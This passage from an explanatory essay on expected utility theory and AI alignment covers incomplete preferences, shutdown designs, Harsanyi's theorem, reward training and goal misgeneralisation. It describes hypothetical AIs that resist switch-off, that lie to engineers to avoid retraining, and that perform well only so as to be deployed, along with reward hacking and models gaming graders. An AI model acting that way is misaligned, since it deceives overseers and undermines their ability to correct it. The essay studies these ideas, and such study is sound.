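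This protection requires Mina to remember what she has given up. If she holds B after giving up A+, she must refuse A, while a friend with the same preferences who was never offered A+ may accept A. Shah's recipe would still give Mina a utility function over whole histories. Thornley claims that she has none over jobs, and we need a function over such ordinary things to predict what she will do next.

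### Pizza, vetoes and contracts

John Wentworth had reached a similar view by thinking about financial markets. In his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, he argued that a market of utility-maximising traders can lack a utility function of its own and still be impossible to exploit. Such a market resembles a committee that keeps what it has unless every member agrees to change. He proposed describing any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a committee of this kind.

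Four years later Wentworth withdrew the argument, after Nate Soares persuaded him that the members would make deals. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine having to share a pizza. John Wentworth values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1, while David Lorell values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

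Suppose that on half the days they have a mushroom pizza and somebody offers them anchovy for it. On the other days they have anchovy and somebody offers pepperoni. If they veto both trades, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time.

John: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

David: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time.

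John: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

David: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5

Both gain, because they eat as much anchovy as before and pepperoni has replaced the mushroom. The pair also now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, so a single utility function describes its preferences.

The contract needs an adjustment if one offer comes more often than the other. If the pepperoni offer comes on three days in four, giving up both vetoes lowers David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. They can instead draw lots as they sign, so that David has only a one in three chance of losing his veto. This raises David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system with incomplete preferences of this kind can always gain by completing them, and so will tend to become a maximiser.

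They list several weaknesses themselves. The contract may fail if John and David disagree about which offers are likely. The two also think about the future when they sign, but ignore it when they trade. Thornley's reply concentrated on this last point, arguing that the committee loses out because it applies its veto rule to each swap separately. A committee that compared whole plans would see that accepting both swaps is better for both members, and would stick to that plan. It wouldn't need a permanent ranking of the toppings, and could still choose either mushroom or anchovy when nothing else depended on the choice.

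Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the comparison of plans into an exact rule. At each choice, the agent sets aside any plan it likes less than another still available. From the rest, it may pick any plan that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The rule also never requires the agent to choose something it likes less.

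One might worry that after enough choices the rule would fill in all the gaps, so that the agent ended up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't occur when the agent can foresee its possible choices. If unexpected options turn up, it can occur only up to a limit. Mina may have to refuse some of the poorer jobs because she has turned down better ones, but her choice between the best job in Lisbon and the best job near her parents always remains open. (The proof assumes, among other things, that chance plays no part in what she is offered.)

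These results answer the claim that incomplete preferences must make an agent worse off, but they don't answer all of Wentworth and Lorell's argument. Training might produce an AI that judges each choice in isolation, and a designer or training process that accounted for later choices could then get better results by completing the AI's preferences. That would make the AI more like a maximiser whether or not it had noticed anyone exploiting it.

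### What an AI would gain from consistency

Even a sound money pump for every axiom would only show that an inconsistent AI could lose something. The AI would still need a good reason to become consistent. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023), the most thorough analysis of the argument, examines whether it would have one.

Bales agrees with Shah that we learn nothing from knowing only that an AI maximises expected utility. He also finds that no exploitation argument exists for continuity, the axiom that no outcome is so terrible that an agent would refuse every gamble containing it. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some disaster, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a billion. This looks odd, but the agent gets a real reduction in risk each time, so it has not accepted a sure loss. Bales thinks an AI designed to promote wellbeing might behave like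 this if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

He sides with Gustafsson on completeness. He suspects that the money pump succeeds if we only want to model how an AI behaves, though he doesn't argue the point. Petersen's proofs seem to count against this view, since they describe an agent that nobody can pump even though its choices are incomplete.

His most original argument is that full consistency may not be worth the effort. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can give a board inconsistent preferences even when each member's are consistent. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a cycle like Maurice's. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards still vote, so either rivals rarely find a way to exploit the cycle or voting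 has advantages that outweigh the danger.

To run a money pump, an exploiter has to know the victim's preferences and control the goods being traded. Bales observes that people who take advantage of others usually do it by lying to them, threatening them or knowing more than they do. An agent that satisfies all four axioms is as vulnerable to fraud as anyone else.

Making an AI consistent also takes money and computation. Suppose it would cost £10,000 in extra training to remove an inconsistency that has a one in a thousand chance of losing the owner £1 million. The expected saving is £1,000, so an owner who maximised expected profit would leave it in. The owner might instead spend the money on training the AI to recognise fraud. The computation needed to keep every preference consistent grows quickly as the AI's picture of the world becomes more detailed.

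Bales raises another problem for the idea that an AI would correct its own successors. An AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could design a successor without the cycle by reversing the last preference. But that successor would pay to swap C for A, which the first AI considers worse. Omohundro had assumed that a machine would gain by repairing such flaws, but Bales shows that the repair also discards one of the preferences the machine would use to judge it.

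He still thinks the argument shows that efforts to make AI capable will probably push it closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it often meets or in which people could easily exploit it. This is close to Grace's view. A prediction about resources or survival also requires some knowledge of the AI's utility function, perhaps from studying current training methods or from arguing that simple functions are more likely. That knowledge might then be more informative about the AI than the theorem is.

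### Breaking the axioms on purpose

If rationality doesn't force an agent to satisfy the axioms, a designer may choose to build one that violates them. Thornley became interested in incomplete preferences because of the off-switch. A maximiser leaves the switch alone only while it values running and shutdown exactly equally, and any news can make it prefer one to the other. An AI that can't compare the two would be steadier, because a small improvement in its prospects would give it no reason to keep people away from the switch, just as £500 doesn't settle Mina's choice.

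A critic of Petersen's proposal doubted that it would make anyone safer. Petersen had described a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but Petersen saw no problem in that because it could have gone either way at the start. The critic replied that an AI might choose just as arbitrarily between a plan in which people press the shutdown button and one in which they don't. It might then carry out its plan with complete determination and stop anybody who tried to change it, even though it could have chosen the other plan at the start. The objection doesn't refute Petersen's proofs, but it shows that an agent that can't be exploited may still resist being switched off.

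In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for giving up both completeness and continuity. They study a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn what they are. The robot can act, do nothing, or let the person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If it acts alone, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it asks, and she always judges correctly, she will allow the action only when it is good, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. Even if she is wrong one time in ten, asking gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, it gets 10 by acting alone and only 9 by asking someone who makes mistakes at that rate. Benavoli and colleagues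 prove that a robot working for a fallible person must represent its own uncertainty about her preferences to remain under her supervision.

Incompleteness matters here because companies collect preferences by asking people which of two answers from a language model is better, usually without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone in Mina's position might choose the first answer today and the second tomorrow. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will treat this as a mistake and conclude that she is less reliable than she is. In the example above, it would then have less reason to consult her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want models of human preferences that allow for options a person can't compare.

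Their answer to the shutdown problem drops continuity by giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over the robot's other work. One can picture the robot's utility as a pair of numbers, the first for whether it obeys the instruction and the second for how well it does its task. The robot compares options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Obeying and achieving nothing gets (1, 0), which beats the (0, 1,000,000) it would get by disobeying and doing its task extremely well. No ordinary utility function can represent this ranking across every possible amount of work and every gamble, because no amount of work makes up for even a small added chance of disobedience.

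Such a robot would also behave as Bales described, paying a penny each time for ever smaller reductions in risk. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an AI that handles refunds for an online shop. If checking its connection once more could always make it slightly more certain of receiving the instruction to shut down, it would have reason to do that first, and the customer might never get her refund. The designers would have to specify how small a risk the robot may ignore.

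## From 2020: the objection that the model carries a utilitarian ethics

Some critics regard maximising expected utility as utilitarianism in mathematical form. On this view, anyone who builds a machine to maximise anything, or pictures advanced AI as such a machine, has adopted a moral theory along with its well-known faults. The critics consider this a larger moral choice than deciding, later, how small a risk a robot may ignore.

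### Reinforcement learning as a moral theory

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that a reinforcement learner is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian", who judges each act by the pleasure and pain it produces. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. It is usually described as having a reward signal that rates the agent's latest step, a value function that estimates how much reward will follow in the long run, and a policy that matches situations to actions. Roff argues that in both reinforcement learning and hedonistic act utilitarianism, the standard of goodness lies outside the agent, the aim is the largest possible total, and an immediate signal (reward or pleasure) guides the agent towards what will be best later.

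We can test this objection by splitting utilitarianism into parts, as Greaves does in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In the textbook version, well-being consists of pleasure, the goodness of a situation is the sum of everyone's well-being, and one ought to bring about the best situation. A reinforcement learner resembles only the last part. Its reward is a number chosen by engineers and need not have anything to do with pleasure. It adds up its own rewards over time, whereas a utilitarian adds up the well-being of different people. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for each gram of dust loses no points if it trips a visitor, even though the accident lowers the sum of well-being.

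One of Roff's own examples of an act utilitarian fits an egoist better. Her act utilitarian pushes into a queue because she thinks her time is worth more and she will enjoy saving it. But suppose she saves ten minutes and makes each of the twelve people behind her wait one minute longer. If every minute matters equally, she gains 10 and they lose 12, so an act utilitarian would not push in, though an egoist would. Roff says elsewhere that utilitarianism is not egoism. She also concedes that a reinforcement learner is not inherently social and has no moral feelings, only a reward and an instruction to maximise it. She infers that it will handle side effects even worse than a utilitarian would, which is plausible, but the same facts are also a reason not to call it a utilitarian.

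Roff anticipates the objection that "utility" means different things in mathematics and ethics. She replies that Bellman's work on sequential choice drew on von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose idea of utility has roots in Bentham, and that the concept has the same content in both fields. The concept does have this history, but economists had, at least officially, stopped using the word to mean welfare before AI researchers borrowed it.

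Her comparison works better for some familiar failures of AI systems. In reward hacking, an agent finds a way to earn reward without doing what its designers wanted. In wireheading, it tampers with the reward signal itself. Roff likens wireheading to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users a lifetime of pleasant illusions. In each case the agent gets the signal without the thing it was supposed to indicate. This is more a problem for hedonism than for utilitarianism as a whole, because a utilitarian who could do more good outside the machine would have to stay out of it.

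Roff also compares an AI's harmful side effects to the utilitarian's disregard for rights, but these faults have nearly opposite causes. A utilitarian may violate one person's rights because she has counted everybody's welfare and found that others would gain more than that person loses, whereas the vacuum cleaner trips the visitor because its calculation doesn't include anybody's welfare.

As a remedy, Roff suggests borrowing the virtue of moderation, so that an agent can tell when it has "had enough" reward. Designers could do this without giving up the maximiser. If utility rises by 1 for each of the first ten units of reward and then stays at 10, an eleventh unit is worth nothing to the agent. She also advises engineers more generally to treat the design of a reward as a moral decision, which is sound advice whether or not the resulting agent is a utilitarian.

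### Harsanyi's theorem

A more rigorous link between expected utility and utilitarianism dates from 1955. John Harsanyi, whom Broome accused of leaning on the mere word "utility", also had a theorem. Suppose that each person's preferences obey the axioms, and that society's preferences (or those of a moral judge acting for everyone) obey them too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Then, apart from an arbitrary constant, social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

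W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is the fixed weight society gives it, and so on. These conditions allow a weight to be zero or negative. All the weights are positive if society also prefers any prospect that is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. For illustration, let Ann's utility for an apple be 0.8 and Bob's for a strawberry be 0.5. On society's scale, a banana each has a value of 1 and a coconut each 0. Suppose that on the same scale a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob has a value of 0.6, and the reverse 0.4.

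Ann finds an apple as good as an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, society should agree with her, so giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. By the same reasoning, giving Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

It remains to find *x*, the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Imagine two ways to use a coin toss. Under the first plan, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. Under the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each of them has the same even chance under either plan, so both are indifferent, and society must be indifferent too:

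0.5x + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.2

x = 0.68 = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5

Social utility is therefore the weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

In the coin-toss example, the second plan always leaves Ann or Bob with a coconut while the other gets a better fruit, and the first never does. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the first plan although neither Ann nor Bob does, and Greaves counts this as a principled reason to reject Harsanyi's condition. The axioms also allow society to favour one person, and in this example Ann's utility counts for one and a half times as much as Bob's. To get equal treatment, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a separate principle that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. Mongin and Pivato (2016) also emphasise that the theorem does not extend well to Savage's framework, in which agents have their own probabilities as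 well as their own utilities.

Some writers have used the theorem to work out what goals a benevolent AI should have. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want after reflection. The post concludes that designers should probably not add a term for equality to the AI's utility function.

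The maximiser model does not by itself imply a utilitarian ethics. Bostrom's paperclip machine obeys all the axioms but breaks Harsanyi's other condition, because when everyone alive is indifferent between two plans, it still prefers the one that yields an extra paperclip. The requirement that a machine's preferences follow ours is a moral premise that has to be added to the mathematics.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

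According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), scholars first praised Harsanyi's theorems as pathbreaking contributions to social ethics, but the economist Amartya Sen later called them hardly relevant to the subject. Sen pointed out that the utilities Harsanyi adds up come from preferences among gambles and need not be proportional to well-being. John Weymark later formalised the objection.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this by supposing that everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome, two people have 5 units of well-being each, and in another, one has 10 and the other has none. Total well-being is 10 in both, so a utilitarian is indifferent. But the utilities add up to √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 in the first outcome and √10 + 0 ≈ 3.16 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal outcome higher. This is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when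 it goes to someone worse off. Designers can therefore make an AI favour the worse off and still satisfy every condition of the theorem.

The theorem does link society's attitude to inequality with people's attitudes to risk. With these utilities, each person would rather have 5 units for certain (utility 2.24) than an even chance of 10 or nothing (expected utility 1.58), and society must be just as cautious about giving everything to one person. To get from the theorem to utilitarianism, one must also argue that people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being.

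Harsanyi thought Sen was only refusing to call the sum utilitarian, and called this a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that nobody before the 1940s had settled what it means for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. In an analogy that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow from her, people can agree on which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" might refer to side length or volume. If "well-being" was similarly vague, Harsanyi was entitled to measure it by utility. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but he did not accept the defence of Harsanyi that Broome and others had based on it. Even if Greaves is right, the theorem supports utilitarianism only for a judge who already defers to what is good for each person.

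### Preferences and the reasons behind them

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to a wider set of ideas, which it calls "preferentist": that people roughly maximise utility, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI serving one person should satisfy her preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Only the last comes close to utilitarianism, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that its defenders in AI often appeal to Harsanyi.

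The critics' main complaint is that a preference leaves out the reasons for it. If a woman picks one film over another, her choice doesn't show whether she found it funnier, kinder or more beautiful, so a machine that has learned only her ranking may guess badly about a third film. Promises are also hard to capture by rewarding each moment separately, because whether today's act keeps a promise depends on what the agent said last month. Ranking options on a single scale also hides hard choices, such as whether to stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. Finally, expected utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences, but not whether those preferences are acceptable.

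AI training already combines the preferences of different people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers, and companies usually pool the judgements of many raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking.

Suppose ten raters rank three answers to a request for a joke. Nine of them put a demeaning joke first, a dull joke second and a refusal last. The tenth, whom the first joke demeans, ranks them in reverse. With 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places, the demeaning joke gets 18, the dull one 10 and the refusal 2. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of this kind of result when most raters are insensitive to discrimination. A utilitarian could object to it too. If the demeaning joke gives nine people 1 unit of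 amusement each and causes the tenth 20 units of distress, it lowers total welfare by 11. The scores don't reflect this loss because they are based only on the order of the raters' preferences, not their strength.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit that it is unsure what its user values, leave choices between incomparable options to her, and refuse to harm others on her behalf. The people affected should negotiate these standards. Where negotiation is impractical, designers could use the standards people would have agreed to. For example, most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto. Companies often do something similar already when they ask raters whether an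 answer is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally like it.

The case for this approach depends on whether people can agree on rules more easily than on a common scale for everyone's welfare. That seems likely for traffic and less so for questions such as abortion. Negotiated rules also tend to favour whoever would lose least by walking away, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that fair agreement would require new political and economic institutions. If designers rely on what people would have agreed to, somebody must work out the terms, which may mean weighing one group's interests against another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept maximising a single reward for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people willingly trade quality against price.

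### The beliefs of the people who build AI

Other critics accuse developers of utilitarianism. This is a separate matter, because an engineer can build a rule-following machine or a paperclip maximiser whether or not they are a utilitarian.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to seven movements they group under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, effective altruism (which tries to find the most effective ways to do good) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future). The paper's thesis, as summarised on DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the values behind much of the drive for AGI have roots in Anglo-American eugenics.

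Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label groups people who disagree, such as Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed up AI. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, an answer to Torres's earlier essays, argues that longtermists need not be total utilitarians, though some have good reasons to be. It adds that Torres quoted Bostrom's list of moral priorities without its opening words, which limited the list to "standard utilitarians".

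Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a more specific accusation in September 2026. In his AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion*, he argues that many people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism and might risk human extinction for the sake of happy machines. Total utilitarians count the well-being of every sentient being equally. If AIs were sentient and got 100 units of well-being from energy that gave humans 1, giving that energy to humans instead of AIs would lower the total by 99. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that considers leaving humans 0.01% of all resources, but with the 100-to-1 ratio, someone who cared only about total well-being would not leave humans even that much.

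Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he fears they would accept some risk of it, for instance by releasing AIs whose judgement they trusted more than the voters'. His evidence about their beliefs is weak. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that one in ten people working in AI would not mind humanity dying out, since they expect its machine successors to be morally better. This is one person's estimate, and someone can think AI morally superior without being a utilitarian. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages between leading figures at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, which show that they know each other's ideas but not that they accept them.

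*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post written for effective altruists, called the essay well-informed and urged them to have an answer ready. Some readers replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about extinction, and that utilitarians have every reason to fear an AI with arbitrary goals, since it would not promote anybody's well-being. A universe full of paperclips and no happiness would be a disaster by utilitarian standards. One reader added that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute impartiality, because slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too.

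Developers may also have simpler motives. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that companies race because they expect somebody else to build the technology if they don't, and because they want to make a lot of money. He added that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity. If competition and money are enough to sustain the race, it would continue without the utilitarians.

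### Agents guided by virtues or rules

Roff's suggestion of moderation raises the question of whether the maximiser model would fit a virtuous machine. In an online debate about such agents, a sceptic argued that maximising is a general method for turning intelligence into effective action, but that nobody has found a general method for turning it into virtuous action. A programmer could write a loyal friend by specifying what such a friend does in each situation. The program would have no tendency to seek power, but the programmer's work would grow with the number of situations. An opponent replied that virtue includes practical wisdom, which involves foreseeing consequences, and that anything that makes decisions implies a utility function.

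Like the function for Shah's twitching robot, a function fitted in this way may predict very little. Suppose an honest medical adviser recommends the wrong drug because it doesn't know about a better one. A utility function fitted to its choices will give the wrong drug a high value. If the adviser then learns about the better drug and recommends it, its score on that function goes down, although its values haven't changed and it is now better at acting on them.

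Turning a virtue into a goal can also change what an agent does. A machine might follow a rule to write down every fault it observes in a factory. If its goal is instead to make the day's record match the number of faults, it could write "0" in the morning and stop the production line.

Prohibitions work in a similar way. Suppose engineers are about to retrain an AI in a way that will make it tell five lies, and it can prevent this by telling them one lie now. If its utility falls by 1 for every lie it ever tells, it loses 5 by being honest and 1 by lying, so it lies. An AI that follows a rule against lying tells the truth and lets the engineers retrain it. This second AI also maximises a utility function, such as one that counts only lies told before the retraining, so an AI can be a maximiser without resisting its engineers.

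Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats prohibitions in the second way. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules and hopes that Claude will be a virtuous agent, but the constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. These restrict Claude's own actions without giving it the goal of preventing such weapons by any available means, so Claude can always comply by refusing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see training on written principles as a step towards the role-based standards they want, although a company that writes the principles itself has not negotiated them with everyone affected. The constitution describes the agent that Anthropic wants, which may differ from the one its training produces.

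## From 2021: what training by reward and by text prediction produces

A company makes a language model from a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It first adjusts the parameters until the network predicts text well, then adjusts them further to make it a useful assistant or agent, often by reinforcement learning. The model's values come from this training, and nobody writes them into its code. At both stages of training an algorithm maximises some quantity, but the finished network does not necessarily maximise anything itself. Since 2021, researchers have been able to test whether it does.

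### Where the maximising happens

In a neural network the parameters, written θ, determine the policy, the rule for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning looks for parameters that give a high value of

J(θ) = E[Σ γ^t · r_t]

where r_t is the reward at step *t*, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 10 at step 2, the total is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

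J has the form of an expected utility, where each outcome is a whole run of behaviour and its utility is the discounted sum of its rewards. But this utility function is part of the training process. In Russell and Subramanian's account, too, the designer keeps the utility function outside the machine.

A single update shows what the reward does. Suppose an office robot comes across some litter and can either bin it or drive on. One parameter sets the probability of binning it, p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). It starts at θ = 0, so p = 0.5. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for binned litter and 0 otherwise. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the robot tries an action and the algorithm then makes the change

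θ ← θ + α · r · ∂ log π(a)/∂θ

where α sets the size of the step and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action taken. For binning, the last term works out as 1 − p. If the robot happens to bin the litter and α is 1, θ rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 to 0.5, and the probability of binning rises to about 0.62. A second success takes it to about 0.71. When the robot drives on, the reward is 0 and nothing changes.

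The reward appears here only as a multiplier in the update. The policy doesn't take it as an input, and the robot may be unable to detect it. If the trainer stops giving rewards and switches off the updates, the robot will keep binning litter 71% of the time.

### What a reward can express

Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004. Under this hypothesis, we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of some numerical reward. If so, a designer can state any goal as a reward, whatever training then produces.

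In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this for Markov rewards, which depend on the present state and action but not on earlier history. They proved that there are tasks that no such reward can express. One of their cases has two states and two actions, like a robot that visits two rooms in turn and decides in each whether to switch on the heater. Its designer wants at least one warm room and doesn't care whether the robot heats only the first, only the second or both.

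Suppose the robot's reward is a₁ for switching the heater on in the first room and a₀ for leaving it off, and b₁ and b₀ for the same actions in the second. Heating both rooms earns as much as heating only the first if b₁ = b₀, and as much as heating only the second if a₁ = a₀. If both equalities hold, the robot earns just as much by heating neither room.

Allowing the acceptable behaviours to have different scores solves the problem. A reward of 1 per heater gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the unacceptable behaviour scores lowest. But this does not work for every task. Suppose the robot must treat the rooms alike, heating both or neither. The acceptable totals are a₁ + b₁ and a₀ + b₀, and the unacceptable ones are a₁ + b₀ and a₀ + b₁. Each pair adds up to the same amount, so the acceptable behaviours cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. The designer can solve this by giving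 the robot a record of what it did in the first room, because the reward in the second room can then depend on that record.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. If preferences among histories obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, the reward for each step can be the change in the utility of the history so far, but calculating it may require remembering the entire past. A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also obey a fifth axiom, about time. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step. For example, if the factor is 1 and the two histories are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them has the extra step at the start.

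The dispute about completeness therefore applies to the reward hypothesis too. No single reward represents the preferences of Mina, who could not compare a job in Lisbon with one near her parents. The theorem also applies when one person holds the preferences and trains a separate agent to serve them. It then shows which goals the designer can express as a reward, but not which goals the agent will acquire.

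### Whether a trained system wants its reward

Alexander Turner, who had proved the theorem about options and power, thought most people in his field were wrong to assume that a clever enough system trained by reward will seek reward. He objects to this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where "reward optimizer" means a system that reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

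Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin at that moment, so the update strengthens its tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no obvious reason to seize it, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses. Turner also answers the objection that an early version of the robot could already be acting for reward. He replies that if the training room had blue walls, we could just as well suppose that the robot was acting for blue walls.

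Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce systems that pursue reward because it selects whatever earns the most reward. He notes that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as a full bin. He also uses Omohundro's argument about protecting goals to support his own view. A robot that cares about clean floors and understands its training will avoid pressing the button itself, because doing so would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons.

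Turner later added a note that the essay is about policy-gradient methods. Other algorithms maximise reward by design, because they compute which action leads to the most reward and take it. Critics replied that the boundary is not firm, because a network trained by policy gradients might learn to plan this way internally. Turner acknowledged a larger gap at the time, which was that he had not analysed systems that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. A language model has already read about rewards, graders and exams, so training could strengthen reasoning about them from the start. Turner has since accepted this point and thinks reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it.

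*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) is based on the idea that a pattern inside a network gains influence if it causes behaviour that earns reward. Very different systems can therefore do equally well in training. One might pursue reward. Another might want as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and perform well so that the company will deploy it. A third might have a collection of habits, each suited to some of the training tasks.

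A coding model that relies on a patchwork of habits may have none that fits an unfamiliar kind of task. A model that works out what the grader will check can score well on such a task immediately, so varied training should favour it. Its advantage shrinks if the company uses only a few grading methods, since a few habits could cover them all. Training also stops well before it reaches the highest-scoring behaviour, so a model may keep much of what it learned from text.

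These systems would behave differently if developers credibly offered a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, although its developers would then try to train the tendency away, while a system that wanted to be deployed would refuse. Training could therefore produce Bostrom's maximiser, but a high score in training is no evidence that it has done so rather than produced one of the other systems.

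### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a trained agent can pursue something other than its reward. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

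In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new setting but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. In the coin experiment, the reward was correct throughout. An agent that sought the coin and one that ran to the right would both have earned 10 per level in training, so no update could favour the first over the second. If 2% of the training levels had the coin elsewhere, and the running agent always missed it there, its average would fall to 9.8. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the experiment. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that an agent could learn to reach coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth.

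Even when designers know that training left the goal ambiguous, they may not predict which goal the agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, only opening chests earned reward, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agent collected all of them before opening the remaining chests. It gained nothing from the spare keys, so it seems to have pursued keys as an end and not just as a means of opening chests.

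The results count against inferring an agent's goal from its reward. They are weaker evidence that the agent has a goal in Bostrom's sense, because Langosco and colleagues define goals by behaviour, and "keep moving right and jump when necessary" could be a habit rather than an aim. The researchers also found that the part of the CoinRun network that chose actions and the part that predicted reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the two parts did not share a utility function.

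### Models that reason about their graders

A similar ambiguity arises with language models. In training, a grader, which may be a set of software tests or another model, scores their answers. As long as the grader rewards what the company wants, a model that tries to score well behaves just like one that tries to do what the company intends.

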